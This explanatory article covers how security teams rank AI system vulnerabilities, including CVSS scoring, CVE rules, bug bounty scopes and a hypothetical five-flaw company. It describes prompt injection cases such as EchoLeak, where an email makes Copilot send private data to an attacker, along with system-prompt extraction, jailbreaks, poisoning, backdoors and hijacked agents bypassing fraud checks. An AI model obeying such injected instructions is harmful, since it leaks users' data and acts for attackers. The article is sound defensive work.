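# How security teams rank cybersecurity risks to AI systems

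## AI systems, their security flaws and why teams must rank them

Vulnerability prioritisation means deciding which known weaknesses in an organisation's systems to deal with first. Security teams also call it triage, after the hospital practice of deciding which patients to treat first. It developed around ordinary software, where a vendor learns of a fault and publishes a corrected version, which customers eventually install. It still applies to AI systems because they contain plenty of ordinary software. But many also contain language models, which follow instructions in plain English, sometimes from people who aren't authorised to give them, and no existing patch fully prevents this.

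A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that someone could use to break a security rule, such as one that only staff may read customers' files. An exploit is a working way to use a flaw. A flaw counts as exploited only once attackers have used it, not when they merely could. Many flaws in published products have a CVE, a public identifier that helps the vendor, its customers and outside researchers confirm they mean the same flaw.

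### The parts of a deployed AI system

An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools, accounts and people around it. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a statement from the French cybersecurity agency and its counterparts abroad, covers the security of this larger system as well as the weaknesses of single components. That scope seems right, since an attacker can get in through one component and do damage through another.

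*AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, draws a typical system as a chain. A customer types a question into a browser. A program on the company's side checks who the customer is and what they may see, then passes the question to the model or to a document store that the system can search. The answer travels back the same way. The chapter assigns low trust to the customer's side, medium trust to the receiving program, and high trust to the databases and the model. Security engineers drew diagrams like this long before language models existed. A language model is awkward because it sits in the high-trust zone but takes in text straight from the low-trust one.

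An AI model is a large file of numbers produced by training, and the simplest way to attack it is to talk to it. The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), a guide for public bodies from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), cites a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by typing a suitable request. This technique, called prompt injection, places instructions in text that a model reads so that the model acts for the attacker. NCSC-IE says it works because models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious content in the material they process.

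Serving software loads the model onto a machine, takes requests and returns output. It has the same kinds of bugs as other software. An attacker who finds the right bug can run commands on that machine without prompting the model.

Training data is the material the model learned from. In 2016, Twitter users flooded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, with racist and abusive messages. Within 24 hours Tay was posting offensive tweets of its own, and Microsoft took it offline. Retrieval data is what the system looks up while answering, such as manuals, old support tickets or a company wiki. Someone who can edit the wiki can add a false refund policy, and the assistant may repeat it to customers the same afternoon without being retrained.

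An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, querying a database or running code. NCSC-IE describes a hypothetical tax office in which a criminal takes over the agents that handle filings, makes them bypass the fraud checks, and collects refunds on a large scale. The damage in such a case depends heavily on what the agents had permission to do.

An agent needs accounts on other systems, with passwords or keys, to use its tools. Developers sometimes leave a key in the notebook where they wrote and tested the code, which No Starch Press' chapter warns about, and anyone who finds the notebook can log in as the agent. Some agents also take messages from other agents. For example, an attacker who controls a scheduling agent could have it pass instructions to a billing agent that accepts whatever it sends. Researchers have theorised about AI worms that would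 spread from agent to agent this way.

Many parts of an AI system come from outside suppliers, and they can already be compromised when they arrive. In 2025, attackers published malicious packages in public code libraries, then set fake coding tasks for job applicants to get developers to install them. Researchers linked the attackers to the Lazarus Group, a state-aligned hacking group.

### Five flaws in one company

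A hypothetical company uses an AI agent as its customer-service assistant. The agent reads incoming email, looks up customer records, consults an internal knowledge base and sends replies. The company's security team has five flaws on its list and too few people to fix them all this week.

| Flaw | What it allows | Evidence that it works | CVE | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model server | An attacker already inside the company's network can run code on the model server and take total control of it | No known exploit | Yes | 9.3 |
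| 2. Email | An incoming email can make the assistant send out the customer records it can read, without a click from anyone | The company's own testers made it work | No | 8.7 |
| 3. Knowledge base | A privileged employee can plant false documents that the assistant then relies on | The company's own testers made it work | No | 5.8 |
| 4. Long chat | A customer can steer the assistant over a long conversation into wrong answers | The company's own testers made it work | No | 2.1 |
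| 5. Test machine | An attacker on the internet can take total control of an AI workflow tool on a public test machine without live data | Attackers have already exploited the flaw | Yes | 8.7 |

The scores are illustrative and use version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The workflow tool in flaw 5 connects models to other services. Flaws 1 and 5 are also automatable, meaning an attacker can script the attack and run it against many targets.

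In 2025, researchers found a similar email flaw in a real product. The attack, called EchoLeak, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later retrieved that email to help answer a question from its user, it collected private information from earlier chats and sent it to the attacker's server, without the user clicking on anything.

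The closest parallel to the knowledge-base flaw is a hypothetical scenario from NCSC-IE, in which a disgruntled employee of an electricity grid operator alters the records of past consumption. This makes the forecasts wrong, causing shortages in some areas and overloads in others. In both cases the insider uses legitimate access, so stronger defences against outside intruders would not help.

If the team sorts only by score, the model server comes first, the email flaw and the test machine tie for second, and the long chat comes last. This order has two problems. Any stranger with the company's email address could try to exploit the email flaw today, but only someone who has already broken in can reach the model server. The tie also puts a leak of customer records level with the loss of a machine with no live data.

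### Severity, likelihood, risk and decision relevance

Severity is how bad the result would be if someone exploited the flaw, regardless of how likely that is. Likelihood is the chance that someone exploits it within a stated period. A flaw can be high in one and low in the other. Total control of the model server would be a disaster, but nobody is known to have an exploit for it. Attackers are known to exploit the flaw on the test machine, but doing so would give them only a test machine.

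Risk is severity and likelihood taken together, for a particular organisation. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected loss = probability of exploitation × cost if it happens

Suppose the company estimates a 10% chance that an outsider exploits the email flaw within a year, at a cost of $2 million, and an 80% chance that somebody takes over the test machine, which would cost $20,000 to rebuild. The expected losses are $200,000 for the email flaw and $16,000 for the test machine, a more than twelvefold difference between two flaws with the same score of 8.7. These inputs are guesses, and nobody should rely on them heavily, but the email flaw would still have the larger expected loss even if the company had overestimated its probability tenfold.

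Threat rankings depend on the organisation. According to No Starch Press' chapter, a good analysis ranks threats by severity and probability, and a small start-up that rents access to somebody else's model will get a very different list from a multinational selling AI products to clients with strict security requirements. A public severity score cannot capture that difference, because the people who assign it do not know who will run the software, or where.

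A fact is decision-relevant if it could change what the team does. Suppose the team can switch off the test machine this afternoon without disrupting anyone's work. There is no point in spending the morning studying how attackers have been using the flaw, because the team will switch the machine off either way. If the developers insist on keeping it running, the team needs to know whether it holds a working password for the live systems. If it does, the absence of live data on the machine does little to reduce the risk. Whether the email flaw should score 8.7 or 8.9 matters only if the company has a rule with a threshold between those two numbers.

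This distinction matters because the people who investigate flaws are often the people who fix them, so time spent investigating leaves them less time for fixes.

### More flaws than anyone fixes

Security teams rank flaws because even a competent team would struggle to fix them all. Submissions of CVEs to the US National Vulnerability Database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs it, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. NIST's staff added severity scores and other details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. Since April 2026 they have prioritised certain classes of flaw and left the rest for later.

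Growth then became much steeper. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which come from CVE Program records, add up to 47,801 published CVEs in 2025 and 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the year's count passing 100,000 on 18 November, and three days later Epoch AI's total for the year was 100,928.

AI that looks for bugs probably accounts for much of the rise. Reports jumped around the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model can find vulnerabilities on its own, and by 22 May Anthropic had counted more than ten thousand serious bugs that people had found with it, some of them not yet public.

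The raw count somewhat overstates the danger because reporting habits differ between organisations, and because in 2024 the Linux project began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes carried over to older versions. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that researchers at Cisco Talos, a threat intelligence group, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the existing stock of old code. But the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* seems right that, for now, reports are coming in faster than people can check, describe, rank and fix them.

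Severity scores do little to narrow the list of flaws a team must fix. By convention, a CVSS score of 7.0 or more is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". In Epoch AI's data, 53,500 of the CVEs from January to November 2026 fall into one of those two bands, which is half of the total. The critical ones alone number 11,346, or about 34 a day. No single company runs all the affected products, but a team that fixes only high and critical flaws would still have about half of its list to work through.

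Attackers exploit far fewer vulnerabilities than are disclosed. Published CVEs rose 105% in a year, by Talos's count, while additions to the KEV catalog, the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, rose 37%. Microsoft's September 2026 release carried 975 advisories, three of them for flaws that attackers had exploited. The October release carried 1,415, one of them for an exploited flaw.

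Google's analysts found a similar pattern, counting 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double*. That is about one in 400 of the roughly 57,000 CVEs that Epoch AI counted over the same eight months. The true share must be higher, since some attacks go undetected and attackers will exploit some of these flaws later. But it would have to be far higher to make fixing every flaw a sensible use of a security team's time.

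Teams still need to rank flaws rather than fix only the exploited ones, because the KEV list comes too late for the first victims and organisations do not manage to fix even all the flaws on it. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations, and they had fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws they faced in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

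The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. One flaw can affect thousands of machines, each of which may need a test, a restart and somebody's approval. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts the work machine by machine, using records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. The total grew from 68.7 million open or closed instances to 527.3 million in four years, and 35% of instances were still open 28 days after the flaw joined the KEV catalog. Qualys sells tools for automating such repairs, and some of the growth may reflect wider coverage in its records, but Verizon's figures also show an increase.

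The record is worse for AI systems. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 16,500 penetration tests, in which a company pays testers to attack its systems and report what they find. Across all types of test, organisations fixed 52% of findings, and the typical organisation fixed 86% of those that testers rated high risk. In tests of AI and language-model applications, organisations fixed only 38% of high-risk findings, the lowest rate for any type of test, though up from 21% a year earlier. Testers also rated 32% of the findings in these applications high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall.

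Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* attributes the low rate largely to problems inside the models, which security teams often cannot repair. Cobalt ran the tests and has an interest in selling more, but its explanation fits the invented company well enough. The company's team can install a new version of the model server, but it has no update that would stop the assistant from obeying a cleverly worded email. That flaw and the ones in the knowledge base and the long chat have no CVEs, so none of them would appear in the 106,057.

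## Deciding which reports count as vulnerabilities

Before a security team ranks reports, someone has to decide whether each one describes a vulnerability. A rejected report usually gets no severity score and no deadline, so a wrong rejection can do more harm than a slightly inaccurate score. The decision is easy for the model server, where an intruder runs code on a machine they have no right to use. It is harder for the long chat, because the company invited the customer to talk to the assistant, and it isn't obvious that anyone broke a security rule when the assistant gave a bad answer.

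AI vendors disagree about such cases. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 of them handle vulnerability reports. It found that 36% had no public channel for reports, and only 18% had policies that mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that mentioned each risk, all nine accepted reports of unauthorised access to data, 10 of 14 accepted prompt injection, 10 of 22 accepted harmful output, and three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. The numbers are small, but vendors were more willing to accept a report if the harm was one they already knew from ordinary software.

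### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft publishes the tables its staff use to sort reports about its AI products, under the title *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. The ratings run from Low through Moderate and Important to Critical, and for prompt injection they depend on what the attacker gains:

- If the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything, the flaw is Critical.
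- If the same attack needs the user to click on something, it is Important.
- If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, the flaw gets no severity rating, and Microsoft assesses any harmful content separately.

Microsoft applies the same scheme to input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model produces an incorrect output.

The hypothetical company's email flaw would be Critical under this scheme. But if the company removed the assistant's access to customer records and its ability to act on anyone's behalf, the same malicious email could only produce a strange reply. The flaw would lose its rating even though the model would be just as easy to manipulate. For the same reason, a team that dismisses an injection report because the assistant can only produce text should reopen it when somebody gives the assistant a new tool.

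A separate group of ratings covers attacks that uncover secrets by querying the model. Microsoft counts these attacks only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident in the result, and the rating depends on how sensitive the information is.

| What the attacker learns | Confidential information | General information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
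| A property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A training record itself | Important | Moderate | Low |
| The model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

Microsoft no longer counts extracting the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, as a vulnerability. Under this rule, the student who got Bing Chat to reveal its instructions would not have found a reportable vulnerability. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced the first version of the classification in 2023, listed prompt extraction among the new vulnerability types. The current rule seems reasonable as long as the prompt contains nothing secret, so a team that adopts it should first check its own prompts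 for passwords and keys.

Microsoft's current tables also have no category for poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training code or training data. In 2023 Microsoft gave poisoning its own category and required a demonstrable effect on the finished model, such as a backdoor that survived training and that particular inputs could trigger. A poisoned model that could affect other users got a higher rating, while one that affected only the attacker was out of scope. Microsoft reserves the right to rate unlisted flaws, so it would presumably still act on a poisoned model, but outside researchers can no longer look up the likely rating. The company's knowledge-base flaw would not have fitted the old category anyway, because the false documents are retrieval data, not training data.

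Microsoft lists harmful content in a separate table, with categories such as hate speech, self-harm and election misinformation. It marks these reports as in or out of scope for investigation and does not rate their severity. It considers how detailed the response was, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) bind the organisations that assign CVEs, many of which are vendors cataloguing flaws in their own products. The current version, in force since 25 August 2026, forbids them from issuing or refusing a CVE based only on the type of technology, such as AI. A CVE requires a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour without a security impact should not count. The long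 chat does not qualify unless a wrong answer gives the customer something they were not entitled to, such as access to another customer's order.

Another rule, which matters a great deal for AI, is that getting past a defence known to be imperfect should not count as a vulnerability in itself, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific bug. Suppose the company installs a filter that scans incoming email for suspicious instructions, and a tester finds a wording that slips through. The leak of customer records is still a vulnerability, but getting past the filter does not count as another one. Many jailbreaks would not count either, because they defeat training that only makes a refusal more likely.

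The rules otherwise favour issuing CVEs. Assigners should issue one whether or not a fix exists, and also when they cannot decide after a good-faith effort. If a vendor refuses a CVE for a flaw that is already public, or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides. Applying these rules takes more work as AI finds more bugs. The CVE Program has now given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVEs to flaws that their models find in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

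Whether a model can have its own CVE is disputed. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it should not. On this view, a jailbroken model is applying its parameters as trained, and the fault is in the application that did not detect or limit the hostile request. Similarly, if loading a model file runs malicious code, the fault is in the file format or the loading software, and switching to a safe format removes the risk. The CVE Program's AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, while presenting a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get a CVE.

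Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* takes the opposite view. It argues that poisoning and similar attacks fall outside the CVE scheme because they exploit the way models process information, and the company wants that gap closed. NVIDIA's argument works well for the email flaw, which the hypothetical company could fix by limiting what its assistant can do. It is less convincing for a poisoned model that thousands of companies have downloaded, because they all need to learn that the same file is bad and a shared identifier would help. The existing rules may already cover this case, since they allow assigners to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

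### What the bug bounties accept

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each run one, and all three separate security flaws from bad model output, though they use different criteria.

Google set up a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that it would cover security flaws and some kinds of abuse, while complaints about content should go through each product's feedback button. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three, and diverts only content violations. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* therefore seems too broad in reporting that all prompt injections were out of scope.

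OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty in March for problems that may not qualify for its existing security bounty. It accepts prompt injection if an attacker's text can make another person's agent do something harmful or leak that person's data. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological ones.

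The 50% threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing flukes, but an in-house team should not copy it. An attacker who can send email can send a lot of it. If each message independently has probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* messages works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each email has a 10% chance of producing a leak, seven emails have a 52% chance of producing at least one, and 20 emails have an 88% chance. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist a near copy, but an attacker can vary the wording.

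Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 limits its main bounty to infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to email those to a different address. The policy does not name prompt injection, so a researcher with an attack like the one on the company's email assistant would have to argue that the flaw is in the software and not in the model's responses. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful questions, in this case about biological threats.

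Among the vendors Piao and colleagues sampled, eight excluded AI flaws that had no demonstrable security impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered expected. Five excluded problems that researchers could not reproduce reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two excluded flaws they could not patch. The lack of a patch is a poor reason for a company to ignore a flaw in its own system. A company that cannot prevent its assistant from being deceived can still restrict which records the assistant reads.

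### What counts as one flaw

Prompt injection flaws are harder to count than most ordinary bugs. Prompt injection is a persistent weakness of language models, with its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. A team could therefore log one flaw for the model, one for each product that uses it, or one for each attack that works.

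Suppose the company's testers find 13 wordings of the malicious email that work. The earlier rough estimates of expected loss were $200,000 for the email flaw and $16,000 for the test machine. If the team logs each wording separately and splits the probability evenly, each entry has an expected loss of about $15,400, and the test machine ranks above all of them. If the team instead gives every entry the full severity score of 8.7, the email flaw takes up 13 of the 17 places on the list. Both methods change the list even though the danger is the same. Logging each wording separately also rewards useless work, because the team can close an entry by blocking one wording while the attacker rephrases the email.

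A single entry for the model has the opposite problem. Suppose the company also uses the model to summarise public news, with no access to customer data or email. A single severity rating for both uses would either overstate the danger of the news summaries or understate that of the assistant. The entry would also stay open indefinitely, because no update fully fixes the model.

One entry per product usually works best, because what an attacker can achieve depends on the product's permissions, which the company can change. The CVE Program counts problems separately if they can be fixed independently, which gives roughly the same result. If the company stops the assistant from sending records to outsiders, all 13 wordings fail, so they count as one flaw. If an email could also make the assistant leak the records through a web link, and blocking that route needed a separate fix, that would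 be a second flaw. Anthropic similarly pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

The CVE rules also cover products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product. Each vulnerable implementation gets its own CVE if there is a secure way to use that other product; otherwise, they all share one. A developer can use a language model fairly safely by keeping secrets and powerful tools away from it, which suggests that each product should get its own CVE. Assigners have done this in at least some cases. For example, a record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, covers a prompt injection in GitLab, a tool for managing software projects. The injection let an attacker read a private issue.

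Separate entries hide what the products have in common. When a new attack works against one assistant, the team should try it on every other product that uses the same model, so the entries for those products need a shared label.

### Whether harmful content belongs on the same list

One reason to handle content problems separately from vulnerabilities is that different people fix them. An engineer can repair a broken permission check in an afternoon, whereas a model that gives dangerous advice may need new training. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the feedback button records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour. The severity of content problems is also harder to measure. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bounty platform Intigriti, points out that payment tables work because ordinary kinds of bug have a stable, objectively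 measurable impact. A rude sentence doesn't, because it may matter far more in a children's app than in a coding tool.

Much harmful output also adds little to what an attacker already has. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI abuse before the new programme, excluded answers to harmful questions if they were already online. OpenAI similarly excludes information that people can easily find with a search engine.

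The main argument against separation is that reports get lost between channels. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, and found that even experienced AI researchers struggled to work out where to report a flaw. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Some flaws affect many companies' models, but recipients do not share reports by default, so the finder has to file a separate report with each. Longpre and colleagues propose a single form that accepts every kind of flaw, starts with a few sorting questions, and sends the report to whoever needs it. They show that the present system confuses people, but offer less evidence on how much faster a single form would get flaws fixed.

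Their survey also weakens Google's argument about the feedback button. They agree that developers need details such as the model version and how the user reached the model, but most reporting forms have no standard way to collect them. A better form could gather much of that information without a separate channel.

Separation may also draw attention away from the failures the public sees. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 public AI incidents and found that most incidents concerned content safety, while vendors and academics concentrated on technical flaws. The comparison probably overstates the mismatch, because anyone can screenshot an offensive reply, while a quiet data theft may never reach a public database.

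On balance, the arguments for separation support separate rating scales and repair teams, but not separate places to submit reports, because a person reporting a strange answer often can't tell whether it is merely wrong or a sign that somebody has tampered with the knowledge base. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by letting its safety and security teams pass reports between their two programmes.

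### The five flaws under each set of rules

The table below applies each set of rules to the company's flaws, as if the organisation named at the top ran the system. Several entries are judgement calls because the rules do not cover the exact case.

| Flaw | Microsoft | CVE Program | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model server | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop until someone has a working exploit |
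| 2. Email | Keep as Critical | Keep, but no CVE unless it becomes public | Keep | Keep if it works at least half the time | Unclear |
| 3. Knowledge base | No severity | Probably drop | Unclear | Unclear | Drop |
| 4. Long chat | No severity | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 5. Test machine | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Depends on the age of the patch |

Anthropic's column is the strictest because its bounty requires a working demonstration, excludes attacks involving insiders, and excludes widely publicised flaws whose patch is less than 30 days old. These limits are sensible for deciding which outside reports to pay for, especially now that AI can write thousands of plausible but false ones, but they would be bad rules for the company's own list. The company can know that its model server runs a vulnerable version without having a working exploit, and it should not set aside a newly published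 flaw for 30 days when attackers are already using it.

The knowledge-base flaw is the one most likely to be overlooked. Because the employee uses access that the company granted, it looks like a personnel matter to the security team and a security matter to everyone else. Either way, a false refund policy would cost the company money, and a routine fix is to have a second person approve changes before the assistant can read them. The long chat can reasonably go to the team that runs the assistant, with a note to return it to the security team if the assistant gains the power to issue refunds.

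## Scoring how severe a flaw is

The five example flaws came with CVSS scores between 2.1 and 9.3. Each score is based on eleven judgements about the flaw, several of which are debatable for AI systems.

### The base metrics

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports the teams who respond to security incidents. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has eleven base metrics, and a scorer picks a value for each. Five of them, the exploitability metrics, describe how hard the attack is. The other six describe the harm, three for the vulnerable system (the product that contains the flaw) and three for subsequent systems (anything else the attack damages). In each group of three, one metric covers loss of confidentiality (someone sees information they shouldn't), one covers loss of integrity (information stops being trustworthy) and one covers loss of availability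 (the system stops working).

The email flaw's 8.7 comes from these choices:

| Metric | Possible values | Email flaw | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network | Anyone on the internet can send the company an email |
| Attack Complexity | Low, High | Low | The attacker has no security mechanism to get around |
| Attack Requirements | None, Present | None | The attack does not depend on special conditions |
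| Privileges Required | None, Low, High | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User Interaction | None, Passive, Active | None | The assistant reads incoming mail by itself |
| Vulnerable system: confidentiality | High, Low, None | High | The attacker receives customer records |
| Vulnerable system: integrity | High, Low, None | None | The attack alters no data |
| Vulnerable system: availability | High, Low, None | None | The assistant keeps working |
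| Subsequent systems: confidentiality, integrity and availability | High, Low, None for each | None for all three | The scorer treats the records as part of the assistant |

Confidentiality is High even though the attacker may not get every record, because a partial loss that does direct, serious damage counts as High. The scorer must also assume the attacker already knows the product well, so the effort of finding the flaw does not lower the score.

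### From eleven choices to one number

Version 3.1 of CVSS gave each choice a numerical value and combined the values with a formula explained in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. Version 4.0 relies on a ranking by experts. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the metrics, including some optional ones, allow about 15 million combinations, too many to rank individually. FIRST's committee sorted them into 270 groups of similar severity and repeatedly asked experts which of two groups was worse. It turned the answers into a ranking with Elo, a method for rating chess players from their game results. Five committee members then marked where low, medium, high and critical should begin, and the committee averaged their marks.

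The resulting scores sit in a lookup table, which Debian's *constants4.py*, a file from a free CVSS calculator, reproduces. The worst combination in the email flaw's group scores 8.8. The email flaw is slightly milder, because that worst combination also includes some loss of integrity and a total loss of availability. This puts the flaw three steps down a scale of eight, and the next group on that scale scores 8.0. Three eighths of the 0.8-point gap is 0.3. The calculator averages this with three zeros, one for each of the other scales on which the flaw is as bad as its group allows:

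8.8 − (0.3 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 8.725, which rounds to 8.7

These small adjustments are meant to be no larger than the experts' uncertainty about the order of the groups, so a team should not give much weight to the difference between 8.7 and 8.8.

NIST checked how well the older formula matched the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found an average gap of 0.13 points, well within the 0.5 that CVSS treats as acceptable. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it does not show whether two analysts would pick the same values for the same flaw, which matters far more.

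### How far one judgement moves the score

The most debatable choice for the email flaw is User Interaction, where Passive seems to fit better than None. EchoLeak, the similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed no click, but it worked only once the victim had asked Copilot a question. FIRST reserves None for attacks that need nothing from any person except the attacker. Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction with the vulnerable system and the attacker's material, such as visiting a web page that someone has tampered with, and asking an assistant an innocent question looks a lot like that.

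The hypothetical company's assistant opens mail without anyone asking, so None is right. If it read a message only when an employee asked for a summary, Passive would fit better, and the score would fall from 8.7 to 7.1. Other defensible changes also move it:

| Change to the email flaw's metrics | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.7 | High |
| User Interaction is Passive | 7.1 | High |
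| User Interaction is Active | 6.9 | Medium |
| Attack Requirements is Present | 8.2 | High |
| The attacker also takes confidential data from a subsequent system | 9.2 | Critical |
| The attacker takes confidential data only from a subsequent system | 7.7 | High |

The last two rows depend on what the scorer counts as part of the assistant. In FIRST's example, a database that serves only a smart speaker counts as part of the speaker. A customer database that billing and sales also use would more naturally be a subsequent system, and the score would then drop by a full point even though the attacker steals the same records. This problem is common with agents because they spend much of their time working in other people's systems.

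### One flaw with three published scores

Published scores for the same AI flaw can differ widely. NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* describes a prompt injection flaw that lets a user make EmailGPT, an AI email service, reveal its hidden system prompts or follow unwanted instructions. Vulners' *CVE-2024-5184 Prompt Injection in EmailGPT* (2024) lists a CVSS score of 6.5 under version 3.1 and 8.5 under version 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 9.1 under version 3. A company that fixes critical flaws first would treat this one as urgent or leave it for later, depending on which website it checked.

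The change from version 3.1 to version 4.0 accounts for only 0.6 of the two-point gap between 6.5 and 8.5. In the version 3.1 entry in Vulners, the attacker needs no privileges and does no damage beyond the service itself, while in the version 4.0 entry the attacker needs low privileges and does the maximum damage to subsequent systems. Scoring the flaw under version 4.0 with the version 3.1 assumptions gives 7.1, so the other 1.4 points come from different judgments about the flaw.

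Both entries also set Attack Vector to Adjacent, which is for attackers on the same local network or inside the same restricted domain. This seems to conflict with NVD's description, which says that anyone with access to the service can exploit the flaw. The damage is also debatable. Under Microsoft's current rules, for example, the leak of a system prompt would not count as a vulnerability.

A team can check a CVSS score by asking for its vector, the line of abbreviations that records each choice behind the score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too. If two analysts score the same flaw 6.5 and 8.5, they can compare vectors to find the choices they disagree on. They can settle some of these, such as whether the attacker needs an account, by testing.

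### Where the metrics fit AI flaws badly

Language models are partly random, so the same attack may work once and fail the next time. CVSS has no metric for success rate, and its Attack Complexity metric explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. The nearest fit is Attack Requirements, whose examples include a race condition, a bug that an attacker can trigger only with the right timing and may have to try repeatedly. A scorer who treats an unreliable prompt injection like a race condition will set Attack Requirements to Present, whether the injection works nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

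That choice takes half a point off the email flaw's score but three points off the long chat's. The long chat's score of 2.1 is based on the attacker having a customer account, a member of staff later relying on the wrong answer, a low loss of integrity, and Attack Requirements being Present because the attack often fails. Changing only Attack Requirements to None raises the score to 5.1. Frequent failure is a poor reason to lower the score that much, because a customer can keep repeating the attack.

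Usage costs fit even worse. Companies often pay for a model by the amount of text it processes, so an attacker can run up the bill by sending it long, pointless tasks. FIRST lists monetary losses among the things outside the scope of CVSS. Suppose anyone can do this to the company's assistant by email:

- If the assistant keeps working normally and the company simply pays, there is no impact to score, and the result is 0.
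- If the assistant slows down, availability is Low, and the score is 6.9.
- If the company has a spending cap and the assistant shuts down on reaching it, availability is High, and the score is 8.7.

The spending cap is a sensible precaution that limits the loss, yet it raises the flaw's CVSS score from the bottom of the scale to just below critical. A team should record the severity of this kind of flaw in money rather than rely on CVSS.

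Wrong decisions are the third case that is hard to score. When a customer talks the assistant into a bad answer, nobody has read a secret, altered a file or stopped a service. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, which seems to cover a false answer, but it describes High and Low integrity loss in terms of modified data. A strict scorer could therefore choose None and give the long chat a 0. Choosing Low would give it 2.1, and choosing High would give it 5.9.

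FIRST tells scorers to count only what the attacker gains. In the knowledge-base flaw, the privileged employee could already edit the documents, so the scorer should count the assistant's false answers and what customers or staff do because of them, not the edits themselves. If those answers could injure someone, as in a hospital, the organisation running the system can use a special Safety value when it adjusts the score. There is no equivalent value for answers that cause only financial harm, such as the loss of someone's savings.

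CVSS also has no metric for how freely a system can act on its own. AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, is meant to measure this.

### Scoring many AI attacks at once

Researchers have tried scoring whole collections of AI attacks to see whether general methods can tell them apart. An early attempt, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024), covered 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning and model theft. The researchers rated the attacks with four systems: CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's risk rating and DREAD, an older method. Three language models chose the values, and the researchers reviewed the models' reasoning.

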